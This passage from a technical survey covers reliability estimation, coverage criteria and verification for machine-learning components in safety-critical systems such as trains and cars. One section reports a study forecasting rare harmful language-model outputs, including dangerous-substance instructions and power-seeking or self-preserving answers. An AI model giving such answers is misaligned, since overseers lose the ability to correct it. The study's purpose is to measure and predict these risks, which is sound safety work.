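Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also combine a partition with the operational profile, but their classes are far smaller. They divide the input domain into m cells, each a small region of nearly identical inputs. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input in operation falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the component misclassifies an input from that cell. The overall failure rate is then the weighted sum

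λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m.

If three cells have weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the component fails on 0.1%, 1% and 20% of inputs in them respectively, the weighted failure rate is 0.07% + 0.2% + 2% = 2.27%, and the least common cell accounts for most of it.

The equation is exact, but someone has to estimate every number in it. Dong and colleagues show how, using a set of points in a square that Siemens Mobility published as a challenge. A point might represent a traffic light, which the component has to classify as red or green. From the distances between points with different labels, they estimate that the right answer does not change within 0.004013 units, so they divide the square into cells 0.004 units wide. This gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.

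They estimate each cell's weight by smoothing the collected points into a continuous density. They estimate its error probability by drawing random points inside the cell and counting how many the component gets wrong, which requires knowing the right answer for the cell. If the labelled points in the cell agree, they use that label. If the labels conflict, they count every input in the cell as a failure. If the cell is empty, they use the answer the component gives most often there.

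The table shows their results for the Siemens data and two artificial sets of points. The unweighted average treats all cells as equally likely.

| Data | Error on the test set | Unweighted average over cells | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens data, weighting raises the estimate because the component makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two kinds of point, where inputs are also common. But all three estimates are below the test error, and for the sparse points the difference is almost tenfold. Dong and colleagues say this is because the components are robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely alter the answer. The rule for empty cells may be another reason. If a component gives the same wrong answer throughout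 an empty cell, that answer is counted as correct and no errors are recorded. They do assume that the component does better than chance in every cell, and concede that this is a strong assumption if it performs very badly in some regions.

The published upper confidence bound for the Siemens data is 0.49%, barely above the estimate. The published formula gives this bound only if the figures labelled as variances are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

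The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method needs shortcuts for images. Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, 8 for handwritten digits and 16 for small photographs, and estimate the weights from these numbers. They test only a random selection of small regions around the collected images. For the digits and photographs, the unweighted average error in these regions was higher than the test error, unless the developers had trained the network on deliberately disturbed inputs.

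This kind of training also lowered the estimated failure rate of a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel. But on a real wheeled robot that read five kinds of traffic sign, it reduced average precision on test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and judging by the reliability estimate, such training can do more harm than good. The estimates therefore respond to changes in both accuracy and robustness. Checking whether their absolute values are right would require comparing them with failures counted in operation.

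Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions. Besides those about the right answers, they assume that the collected data represent the profile, that inputs are evenly spread within a cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they call hard to justify in practice. They doubt that anyone has an equally rigorous method with weaker assumptions. Ordinary random sampling needs fewer assumptions, but it doesn't account for how the component behaves around each tested input.

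### Very low failure rates

Sampling works well for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but safety requirements for whole systems are often much stricter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for civil aircraft, and less than one failure per trillion hours for a processor in urban trains. The aviation requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

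Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a system. They assumed a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Ten copies running in parallel would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take about 114 years. One failure would still be too few for a firm conclusion. If the software processes ten inputs a second, the same requirement allows fewer than three failures in a million billion inputs.

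Testers who repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement can still face impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from published data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

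Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They explain that frequent faults show up early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find and improve the program less when fixed. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can give confidence that it has not. Retraining a network can also introduce faults, so testers who want a strict bound have to restart their count of failure-free tests afterward.

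For cars, the best-known figures come from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports their result that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to give 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. This is the zero-failure bound for a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers in 2013, and the same fleet would need more than two centuries to drive them.

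*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, still highly recommends probabilistic testing of this kind for software at its strictest safety level, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Credit for earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound takes no account of what engineers knew before the first test. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that this is wasteful if the design gives strong reasons to expect a safe vehicle. Bayesian inference can use such reasons. An assessor states in advance how probable each possible failure rate is, then updates these probabilities using the test results. But nobody can honestly state the whole distribution, and one chosen for convenience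 may be optimistic.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires less prior information. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) describes it, the assessor states only that the failure rate is below some value g with probability θ, and that it cannot be lower than some minimum. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

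If the claim is a failure rate of at most p, with p greater than g, and all n tests pass, it is easy to work out which distribution that is. It places probability θ at g, the worst value the statement allows, and the rest just above p, where a component that fails the claim is hardest to detect. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an assessor needs about 30,000 passed tests under the ordinary bound. If the assessor is already 90% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, about 8,300 are enough. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the method requires about 32,700, which is more than the ordinary bound requires without any prior evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise conclude that the method can make the required amount of road testing feasible if confidence in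 the vehicle is already relatively high.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives an example in which the method reduces the fatality-free miles required from 275 million to 69 million. The formula above gives the same figure for an assessor who starts 90% sure that the rate is below one death in 10 billion miles. The advantage disappears if deaths occur. Kalra and Paddock's other calculation covers 5 billion miles, over which one would expect about 43 deaths. If a fleet did cause 43, conservative Bayesian inference would require 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods that paper compares.

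A small calculation shows why a failure increases the required testing so much. Suppose the assessor who was 90% sure sees one failure, and the lowest possible failure rate is 1 in 10 million. The most pessimistic distribution now puts the 90% at that minimum. This is because a component that good would hardly ever fail, so the failure is strong evidence against the optimistic part of the assessor's belief. Supporting the claim of 1 in 10,000 now takes about 77,000 tests, compared with 47,400 for the ordinary bound.

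The method is conservative about the shape of the distribution but takes θ and g as given, so both need support from other evidence. For simple protection software, such as a program that only has to shut down a plant, an assessor might reasonably assign some probability to its having no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for self-driving cars because they rely on imperfect machine learning. Dong and colleagues suggest that their cell-based estimates could provide the prior evidence, but the road test would then also depend on the seven assumptions behind those estimates.

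*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* also extends the method to cases where assessors doubt that successive miles are independent. In its examples, failures increase the amount of testing required, and consecutive failures increase it further.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Testers can also try to learn more from each test. Li and colleagues assume that testers have plenty of unlabelled images collected in operation but can label only a few, because labelling can be expensive. To label a medical scan as malignant or benign, for instance, a hospital may have to perform a biopsy.

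Choosing those few at random gives an unbiased estimate, but it may vary a lot from one sample to the next. The variation is smaller if testers group the images by something related to errors and sample from every group. Li and colleagues tried grouping by the network's confidence in its answers. This worked very well if the network suited its operating context and badly if it did not, which is the situation the test is supposed to detect. They had more success choosing images so that the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, the stage just before the final answer, had a similar distribution to those of the whole collection. In their experiments, this method needed only about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. However, it depends on those outputs remaining related to the errors in operation, and halving 3 billion tests would still leave 1.5 billion to run.

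Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed much further. Testers draw dangerous inputs more often than they occur, then weight each failure by the input's probability in the profile divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a detector fails only in dense fog at night. These conditions make up 1 in 10,000 inputs, and the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 in them. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million, so random testing would need about 10 million images to find one failure. Testers who use only images of dense fog at night need about 1,000, and divide the failure rate they measure by 10,000 to get the overall rate.

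This depends on two new assumptions. The testers must know how common foggy nights are, since a tenfold error in that figure causes a tenfold error in the result. They must also be right that the failures occur in fog. Importance sampling measures a known danger well, but to show that the detector has no comparable weakness in the other 9,999 of every 10,000 inputs, the testers would again need the full number of random tests.

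Dong and colleagues use a related technique, called multilevel splitting, to estimate the probability of failure within a small region. The tester measures how close each input comes to producing an error, keeps the closest tenth, generates new inputs near those, and repeats. If it takes six rounds to reach the errors, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after a few thousand runs instead of several million. The technique assumes that failures can be reached through near misses, so it can overlook an error that has no near misses around it.

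Simulation makes each test faster and cheaper. In 1993, Butler and Finelli saw little hope in accelerated testing. With tests that take a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could meet the aviation target after 16 days of testing, but a flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second and would need more than a million years. They also pointed out that testers have to check each answer, which may take longer than the test.

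Simulation removes part of that difficulty, because the program that draws a pedestrian already has the pedestrian's position. The number of tests also matters less if developers can run many simulations at once. A million simulations, each running 100 times faster than real time, would cover 10 billion hours in about four days. But this assumes that the detector fails as often on simulated images as on real ones. For a failure rate of one in a billion, even a tiny flaw in the simulation could cause an error larger than the rate being measured. Dong and colleagues accept simulation only under certain conditions, including that engineers can justify its fidelity, that it covers enough scenarios, and that they also do some tests in the real world.

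### Extrapolating from the worst observed cases

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that never occurred in the test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. Their method uses the probability of the harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Two queries that both pass a single test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in fifty, a difference that the pass results don't show.

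If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting harmful instructions, the chance that 500,000 queries will elicit them at least once is over 99%. Usually, though, a few queries account for most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues study the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that the logarithm of Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, offers a justification for this. To forecast, they plot −log(−log Q(n)) against log n for the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend a straight line through the points.

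For example, suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, Q(10,000) will be about 1 in 460 and Q(100,000) about 1 in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw nothing worse than 1 in 10,000 would therefore have reason to worry about a release that will receive 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make the forecast, and compared the forecast with the worst query among up to 90,000 others. In 72% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a standard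 distribution to all the queries instead of only the worst, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that can be computed directly. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated harm. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. The method also forecast fairly accurately how often different instructions would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, although such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

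The method assumes that the ten worst queries already belong to the extreme tail and that the tail keeps its shape further out. Jones and colleagues note that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test, and that they checked the forecasts only on sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set, far short of the billions of queries a released model can receive. The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. A developer can approximate this by testing on past users' queries, but people who want harmful answers may change their queries once they see what the model refuses.

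## Rebuilding classes and coverage for learned components

Random sampling can bound a detector's average failure rate, but it takes many tests and doesn't show where to look for weaknesses. Some researchers have therefore tried to bring back equivalence classes and coverage criteria. The classes can be based on what people know about the operating environment or on the internals of the trained network.

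### Believed equivalence

Engineers might expect a component that detects vehicles ahead to work equally well on all images of a straight road in sunny weather, but they can't confirm this by reading its code. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) calls a class of images like this a "believed equivalence" and keeps it only as long as test results are consistent with it.

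Experts first choose categories, such as the time of day and whether there is a vehicle ahead. They divide each category into elements, such as day and night, so that every input belongs to exactly one element of each category. An evaluation function, evl, then gives each test a value, for example "correct" or "wrong". If f is the component, the consistency condition for any two tests a and b is

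a and b have the same element in every category ⇒ evl(a, f(a)) = evl(b, f(b)).

Consistency is a much weaker condition than the uniformity hypothesis because it concerns only the tests already run. A class with one test is always consistent, and so is a class in which the detector fails every test. Consistency is therefore a reason to treat the inputs as a group, but the engineers still have to look at the results.

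A new input breaks a class if it has the same elements as an earlier test but a different value. In Cheng and Yan's example, the weather is sunny and the road is straight, but snow covers the road and the detector misses a white vehicle. If the engineers decide the component is at fault, they modify it until it treats the new input like the others. If they accept the component, they conclude that the class was too coarse and refine the categories in one of two ways.

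Refinement by cut divides an existing element, for example by separating white vehicles from all others. This works only if it separates the new input from the earlier tests that it contradicts. Refinement by expansion adds a category, such as snow or no snow, with the new input on one side and every earlier test on the other. Expansion always restores consistency, but only because the new element contains a single test. Both kinds of refinement record the detector's failure to detect the white vehicle without fixing it, so the engineers still have to decide whether the car may drive in snow.

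Cheng and Yan automated the cuts for two small networks that take a few measurements as input instead of an image. One network keeps a car in its lane using six measurements. They divided its output into five ranges, from a strong left turn to a strong right turn, so a class was consistent if all its tests gave outputs in the same range. Each measurement started as a single interval. When a new test's output fell in a different range from that of an earlier test in the same class, the program moved the new input step by step towards its nearest neighbours among the earlier tests until the output changed range, and cut an interval there.

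| Measurement | Intervals after 1,000 tests | After 40,000 | After 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral velocity | 28 | 39 | 41 |
| Yaw rate | 14 | 21 | 22 |
| Lateral deviation | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Relative yaw angle | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| Previous steering angle | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Measured disturbance | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Possible classes (product) | 51,000 | 6.9 million | 11.7 million |

Cheng and Yan point out that the number of cuts grows slowly after 40,000 tests, because most new tests agree with earlier ones. But the last row shows 11.7 million possible classes after 80,000 tests, so at least 99% of them contain no test. Many of these combinations may never occur on a road, but the method does not identify which ones. The classes also depend on the order in which the program tries the measurements. When it started from the other end of the list, lateral velocity had only one interval after 1,000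 tests, compared with 28 in the original order.

The second network controls a car's acceleration. After 10,000 tests, the program had divided the car's speed into 307 intervals and its distance from the car ahead into 70, and it was still making new cuts.

### Covering combinations of conditions

The number of classes is a problem even without refinement. Cheng and Yan say that an application can easily have 50 categories. If each has two elements, testing every combination takes 2⁵⁰ tests, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

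Combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software, requires far fewer tests. Pairwise coverage requires the tests to include every combination of elements for any two categories, but not for three or more. Fifty categories form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, so 1,225 × 4 = 4,900 tests are always enough.

The true minimum is far lower, because each test covers one combination from every one of the 1,225 pairs. Nine tests are enough. In the first test, every category has its first element. In the other eight, each category has its second element in five tests and its first in the remaining three, and no two categories use the same five. There are 56 ways to choose five tests from eight, which is enough for 50 categories. Any two sets of five overlap, and each contains a test that the other lacks, so these eight tests cover three of the four combinations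 for every pair, and the first test covers the fourth. Nine images are still too few to justify trusting a pedestrian detector, however well chosen they are. Pairwise coverage does not require a test that combines night, rain and dark clothing, so it can miss a detector that fails only when all three occur together.

Refinement can undo full coverage because the new element has appeared in only one test. Restoring full pairwise coverage for 50 two-valued categories takes at most 50 × 4 = 200 additional tests, according to Cheng and Yan's formula.

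Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, had earlier proposed a version with weights, called k-projection coverage. The tester looks at k categories at a time and ignores the rest. Experts give each element a weight, and a combination requires as many tests as the product of its elements' weights. If night and fog both have a weight of 3, the data set needs nine images of fog at night. Coverage is then

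(required tests that the data set contains) / (all required tests),

where both numbers are sums over every possible choice of k categories. Images beyond the required number do not count.

One of their examples, adapted to driving, has six images and three categories: light (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, fog) and road (city, country, motorway). Three images show a clear day in the city, two show rain at dusk in the country, and one shows a foggy night on a motorway.

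| Categories considered together (k) | Coverage if all weights are 1 | Coverage if all weights are 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/9 = 100% | 15/18 = 83% |
| 2 | 9/27 = 33% | 18/108 = 17% |
| 3 | 3/27 = 11% | 6/216 = 3% |

The same six images have a coverage of anything from 3% to 100%, so a coverage figure is meaningless without k and the weights. A small k keeps the requirement manageable. With 20 categories of three elements each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations, but only 1,710 for pairs and 30,780 for triples. (The published figure for triples is 10,260, which counts nine combinations per triple instead of 27.)

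Some combinations cannot occur, and experts can exclude them with rules. These rules make coverage harder to compute, because a program has to check whether each remaining combination is possible. Cheng and colleagues also used integer programming, a method for optimising whole-number choices, to find the scenes that would raise coverage most. They then synthesised images of those scenes to test a component that detects cars ahead. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the method became part of the open-source toolbox nn-dependability-kit.

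The weights reflect how important experts consider a condition, which may differ from how often it occurs. Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial testing for this reason, but the difference matters less if the aim is to find conditions in which the detector does badly.

### Searching for particular defects

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, define a good test set as one that exposes defects. An adequate test set exposes defects of every kind the engineers have identified as critical to safety. The engineers first choose a measure of data quality, such as k-projection coverage, and state which kind of defect it addresses. If the test set falls short of the target, they add data. They then run the component on the new data and check that its performance drops, which is a sign that the data is difficult enough to be useful. They can repeat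 the process with other measures, because each addresses only some kinds of defect.

Sahu and Carlan tried this on a network that marks railway tracks in images. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which is the area where the network's marking and the correct marking overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over the categories. On 1,000 test images the score was 57.68%. The images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a pairwise coverage of 99.71%. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the coverage figure could not show that fog was missing. The score fell to 43.87% when Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, and to 4.83% with random sensor noise.

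Sahu and Carlan's second network recognised stop signs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% with artificial snow added. They also used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates small changes to an image that push the network towards a chosen answer. With these changes, the network mistook other images for stop signs in 25.82% of cases.

These figures do not estimate how often the networks would fail in use, because the process favours data that lower the score. All the additions were also synthetic, since the authors lacked the resources to collect new images. They say that engineers should check whether an artificial disturbance could occur in the ODD before relying on it. Real snow might be easier or harder for the network than synthetic snow, but the drops in score are large enough to justify collecting real images in those conditions.

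### Classes computed from the trained network

Human categories may not match the distinctions a network makes. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) therefore proposes computing the classes from the network itself. The paper applies this to a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h and uses cameras to look for obstacles.

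Gleirscher and colleagues place two images in the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network continues to classify every image along the way as "obstacle". The images belong to different classes if every path between them passes through images that the network classifies as clear track. The network is described as a chain of mappings from the space of images, through the hidden layers, to a number between 0 and 1, where only 1 means "obstacle". Gleirscher and colleagues approximate any abrupt steps in the chain with smooth functions. They then define the length of a path by how much the output changes along it, so a path inside a class has a length of zero, even if the images at its two ends look very different.

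The train also has a second detector, which uses conventional image processing. For this detector, a class is the set of images that follow the same path through the code, as in the speed-warning example.

By construction, the network gives the same answer for every image in a class. But these classes contain only images that the network reports as obstacles, so every obstacle it misses lies outside them. Passing a test in each class therefore cannot show that the network misses no obstacles. Hamlet and Taylor described the same problem for conventional programs.

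To estimate the chance of an undiscovered class, Gleirscher and colleagues use the coupon collector's problem. A collector draws coupons at random and wants at least one of each type. If there are ℓ types and type i turns up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × (1 − e^(−p₂x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_ℓ x))] dx.

The coupons are random images from a large database of obstacles on tracks, and the types are the network's classes. With ten equally likely classes, it takes about 29 images on average to reach all of them. The testers assume that there is another set, u, of obstacles that the network mistakes for clear track, and that an obstacle belongs to u with probability p_u. They calculate how many images they must draw to reach u and all the known classes with high probability. If they draw that many and the network misses no obstacle, they conclude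 with the corresponding confidence that u does not exist. If too many images fall outside the known classes, they retrain the network, compute new classes and start again.

For p_u = 1 in 1,000, the expected number of draws rises from 29 to about 1,000, and a 95% chance of drawing an image from u takes about 3,000. The second figure matches the zero-failure bound of 3/p because the known classes turn up so quickly that they hardly affect the calculation. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend the method on the grounds that ordinary sampling needs too many images when errors are very rare, but coupon collecting needs just as many to find a rare set u. The method does add a check that the sample has reached every class the network distinguishes.

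Their risk figures do not come from this test. They assume that each detector misses 4% of obstacles, since published reports suggest that neither kind currently achieves less than 2%. A module combines a network with a conventional detector and raises the alarm if either finds an obstacle, so it misses one with probability 0.04² = 0.0016, provided that the errors are independent. The train has three modules and brakes unless all of them report a clear track. If an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day, the hazard rate is

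(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is about 300 times lower than the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour that they adopt for freight trains.

The result depends almost entirely on the detectors' independence. If all six detectors missed the same obstacle once in 800,000, the rate would exceed the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking independence by identifying which pixels determined each detector's answer and using a standard statistical test for a relationship between them. Such a test can reveal a strong dependence, but a sample of a few thousand images cannot rule out a joint failure this rare. They also note that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults.

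Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed the idea into a statistical test that gives the network's remaining error probability and an upper confidence limit for it. They argue that testers must consider the network's internal structure, because otherwise they cannot justify claiming that their tests have covered its neurons and the mappings between its layers.

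Wiesbrock reports that Peleska and colleagues get stronger estimates of the required sample size by combining the partition with the training and validation data than by treating the network as a black box. He objects that they assume these data are complete and representative. If no image in the collection shows a person lying between the rails, the calculation will not reveal the gap, and the confidence limit will be too optimistic. He also doubts whether this way of dividing the inputs works for more complex recognition systems.

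*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) raises a doubt about the classes. It presents evidence that the images a classifier assigns to one label tend to form a simply connected region, meaning that the region is in one piece and any closed loop within it can shrink to a point without leaving it. Gleirscher and colleagues, by contrast, state that the images a network reports as obstacles fall into several separate regions. The study constructs surfaces out of small patches of images that should all have the same label. A dense check of two of these surfaces for the image classifier Swin-T found the expected label on 8,444 of 8,450 sampled images. The six exceptions were all in patches that the procedure had accepted because they were small.

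If a train's obstacle detector behaved the same way, all the images it reports as obstacles would form a single class, and one image would cover it. The coupon calculation would then reduce to ordinary random sampling. Sampled surfaces cannot prove that a region is connected, and a classifier of everyday photographs may differ from a track detector. But anyone who wants to use the method should first show that their network has more than one class.

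### Coverage inside the network

Other researchers adapted code coverage to measure which parts of the network the tests exercise. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result, often replacing negative sums with zero. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Wiesbrock describes it as a variant of statement coverage.

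A toy network makes the definitions concrete. Its inputs x and y are the brightness of the upper and lower halves of an image, from 0 to 1. It has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)
h₂ = max(0, y − x)
h₃ = max(0, x + y − 1)

It reports an obstacle if s = h₁ + h₃ − 0.5 is positive.

| Test | x | y | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | obstacle |
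| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | clear |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | clear |
| D | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | obstacle |

With a threshold of 0, tests A and B together activate all three neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, they activate only h₁, so coverage is 33%.

Ma and colleagues proposed finer variants in 2018. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. If each range in the toy network runs from 0 to 1 and k is 5, there are 15 sections, and tests A and B reach five of them. Boundary coverage counts the neurons that a test pushes above or below their training range. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer in at least one test.

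Testers can also apply k-projection to neurons, treating each neuron as a category with the elements "on" and "off". The toy network's three pairs of neurons have 12 combinations, and tests A and B cover six. The toy network can't reach full coverage because h₁ and h₂ can never both be on. Sahu and Carlan used this criterion for their stop-sign network and synthesised images that produced the missing patterns. Pairwise coverage rose to 100%, and the network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in the new images. That result is hard to interpret without checking whether a person would still recognise the signs and whether a camera could record such images.

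Sun and colleagues adapt MC/DC by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. The basic version requires two tests between which exactly one condition neuron switches on or off and the decision neuron changes sign. Tests C and D do this for h₃. h₁ stays on and h₂ stays off, while h₃ switches on and s becomes positive. Tests A and B switch all three neurons at once, so they cover nothing under this criterion despite their perfect neuron coverage. Three further versions use changes in value as well as changes in sign.

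The analogy with MC/DC is imperfect because a condition in a program is only true or false, while a neuron can change its value and stay on. In the toy network, h₂ has no influence on s. Moving from input (0.8, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.6) turns h₂ on, leaves h₁ off and h₃ on, and changes the answer from "obstacle" to "clear". The criterion counts this pair as showing an effect of h₂, but the answer changes because h₃ falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

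Cheng and colleagues object on more basic grounds that developers cannot assign a meaning to a neuron, and can only investigate afterwards what it responds to. A condition in a hand-written program describes a situation the programmer had in mind, so covering it also covers a meaningful part of the input domain. They therefore expect less direct benefit from these criteria than from covering the conditions of use. They also consider the original MC/DC useless for networks, because a network with smooth neurons has no branches, which makes full coverage trivial, and one whose neurons switch on and off has far too many combinations to test.

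Wiesbrock accepts that internal criteria can point to systematic errors, but says they do not address whether the component is good enough for its purpose. Cheng and Yan cite findings that these criteria have limited applicability, although that conclusion depends on experiments about whether coverage predicts failures. A more modest use of the criteria is to generate difficult tests. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend Sun and colleagues' method for finding pairs of similar images to which the network gives different answers, so that developers can repair the network before the expensive class-based test.

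Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo developed, compares each test input with the training data. To calculate the distance-based form, the tester lists the outputs of the chosen neurons for the test input, then searches the training inputs of the class that the network predicts for the one with the closest list. The surprise is the distance between these two lists, divided by the distance from that training input's list to the nearest list from another class. Test D in the toy network has the list (0.3, 0, 0.3). If the nearest obstacle image in the training data has (0.6, 0, 0.1), and the clear-track image nearest to that obstacle image has (0.2, 0, 0), the surprise is 0.36 / 0.41 ≈ 0.87. Surprise coverage divides the range of possible surprise values into intervals and counts the intervals that the tests reach.

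A high surprise value means that an input is unusual for the network, so it can help testers decide which images to label next. The network can still be wrong about an input with a low value. If it responds to a pedestrian in a grey coat almost exactly as it responds to an empty road, the image will have a low surprise value and the detector will miss the pedestrian.

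## Proving behaviour for whole regions of inputs

Testers who divide inputs into classes or measure coverage still run the component on individual inputs and infer how it will behave on the others. Formal verification replaces this inference with a mathematical proof. A trained network is a long formula whose numbers are all known, so a program can analyse a whole region of inputs at once. Sometimes this proves that the output is acceptable for every input in the region, including untested ones.

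Within such a region, the uniformity hypothesis has been proved, so accepting it doesn't require readable code. The proof also establishes the strict, non-probabilistic form of Burton and colleagues' safety contract, where the assumption A(i) is that input i lies in the region.

### Local robustness

The property that engineers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that the output stays acceptable for every input within a stated distance of a given input. For a classifier f, an image x₀ and a distance ε, the usual form is

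|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀).

Each pixel value may change independently by up to ε, so the region is a box around x₀. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. If ε is two levels, the box contains 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. A person would hardly see a difference between these images, but nobody could test them all.

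If f(x₀) is wrong, a proof of robustness shows that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the box. The property also assumes that every image in the box should get the same answer, which is reasonable for two levels but not for a hundred.

### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

The toy network from the previous section is small enough to verify by hand. Without h₂, which does not affect the answer, it computes h₁ = max(0, x − y) and h₃ = max(0, x + y − 1) and reports an obstacle if s = h₁ + h₃ − 0.5 is positive. Test D had x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, which gave s = 0.1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the answer stays "obstacle" if each brightness value changes by up to 0.02.

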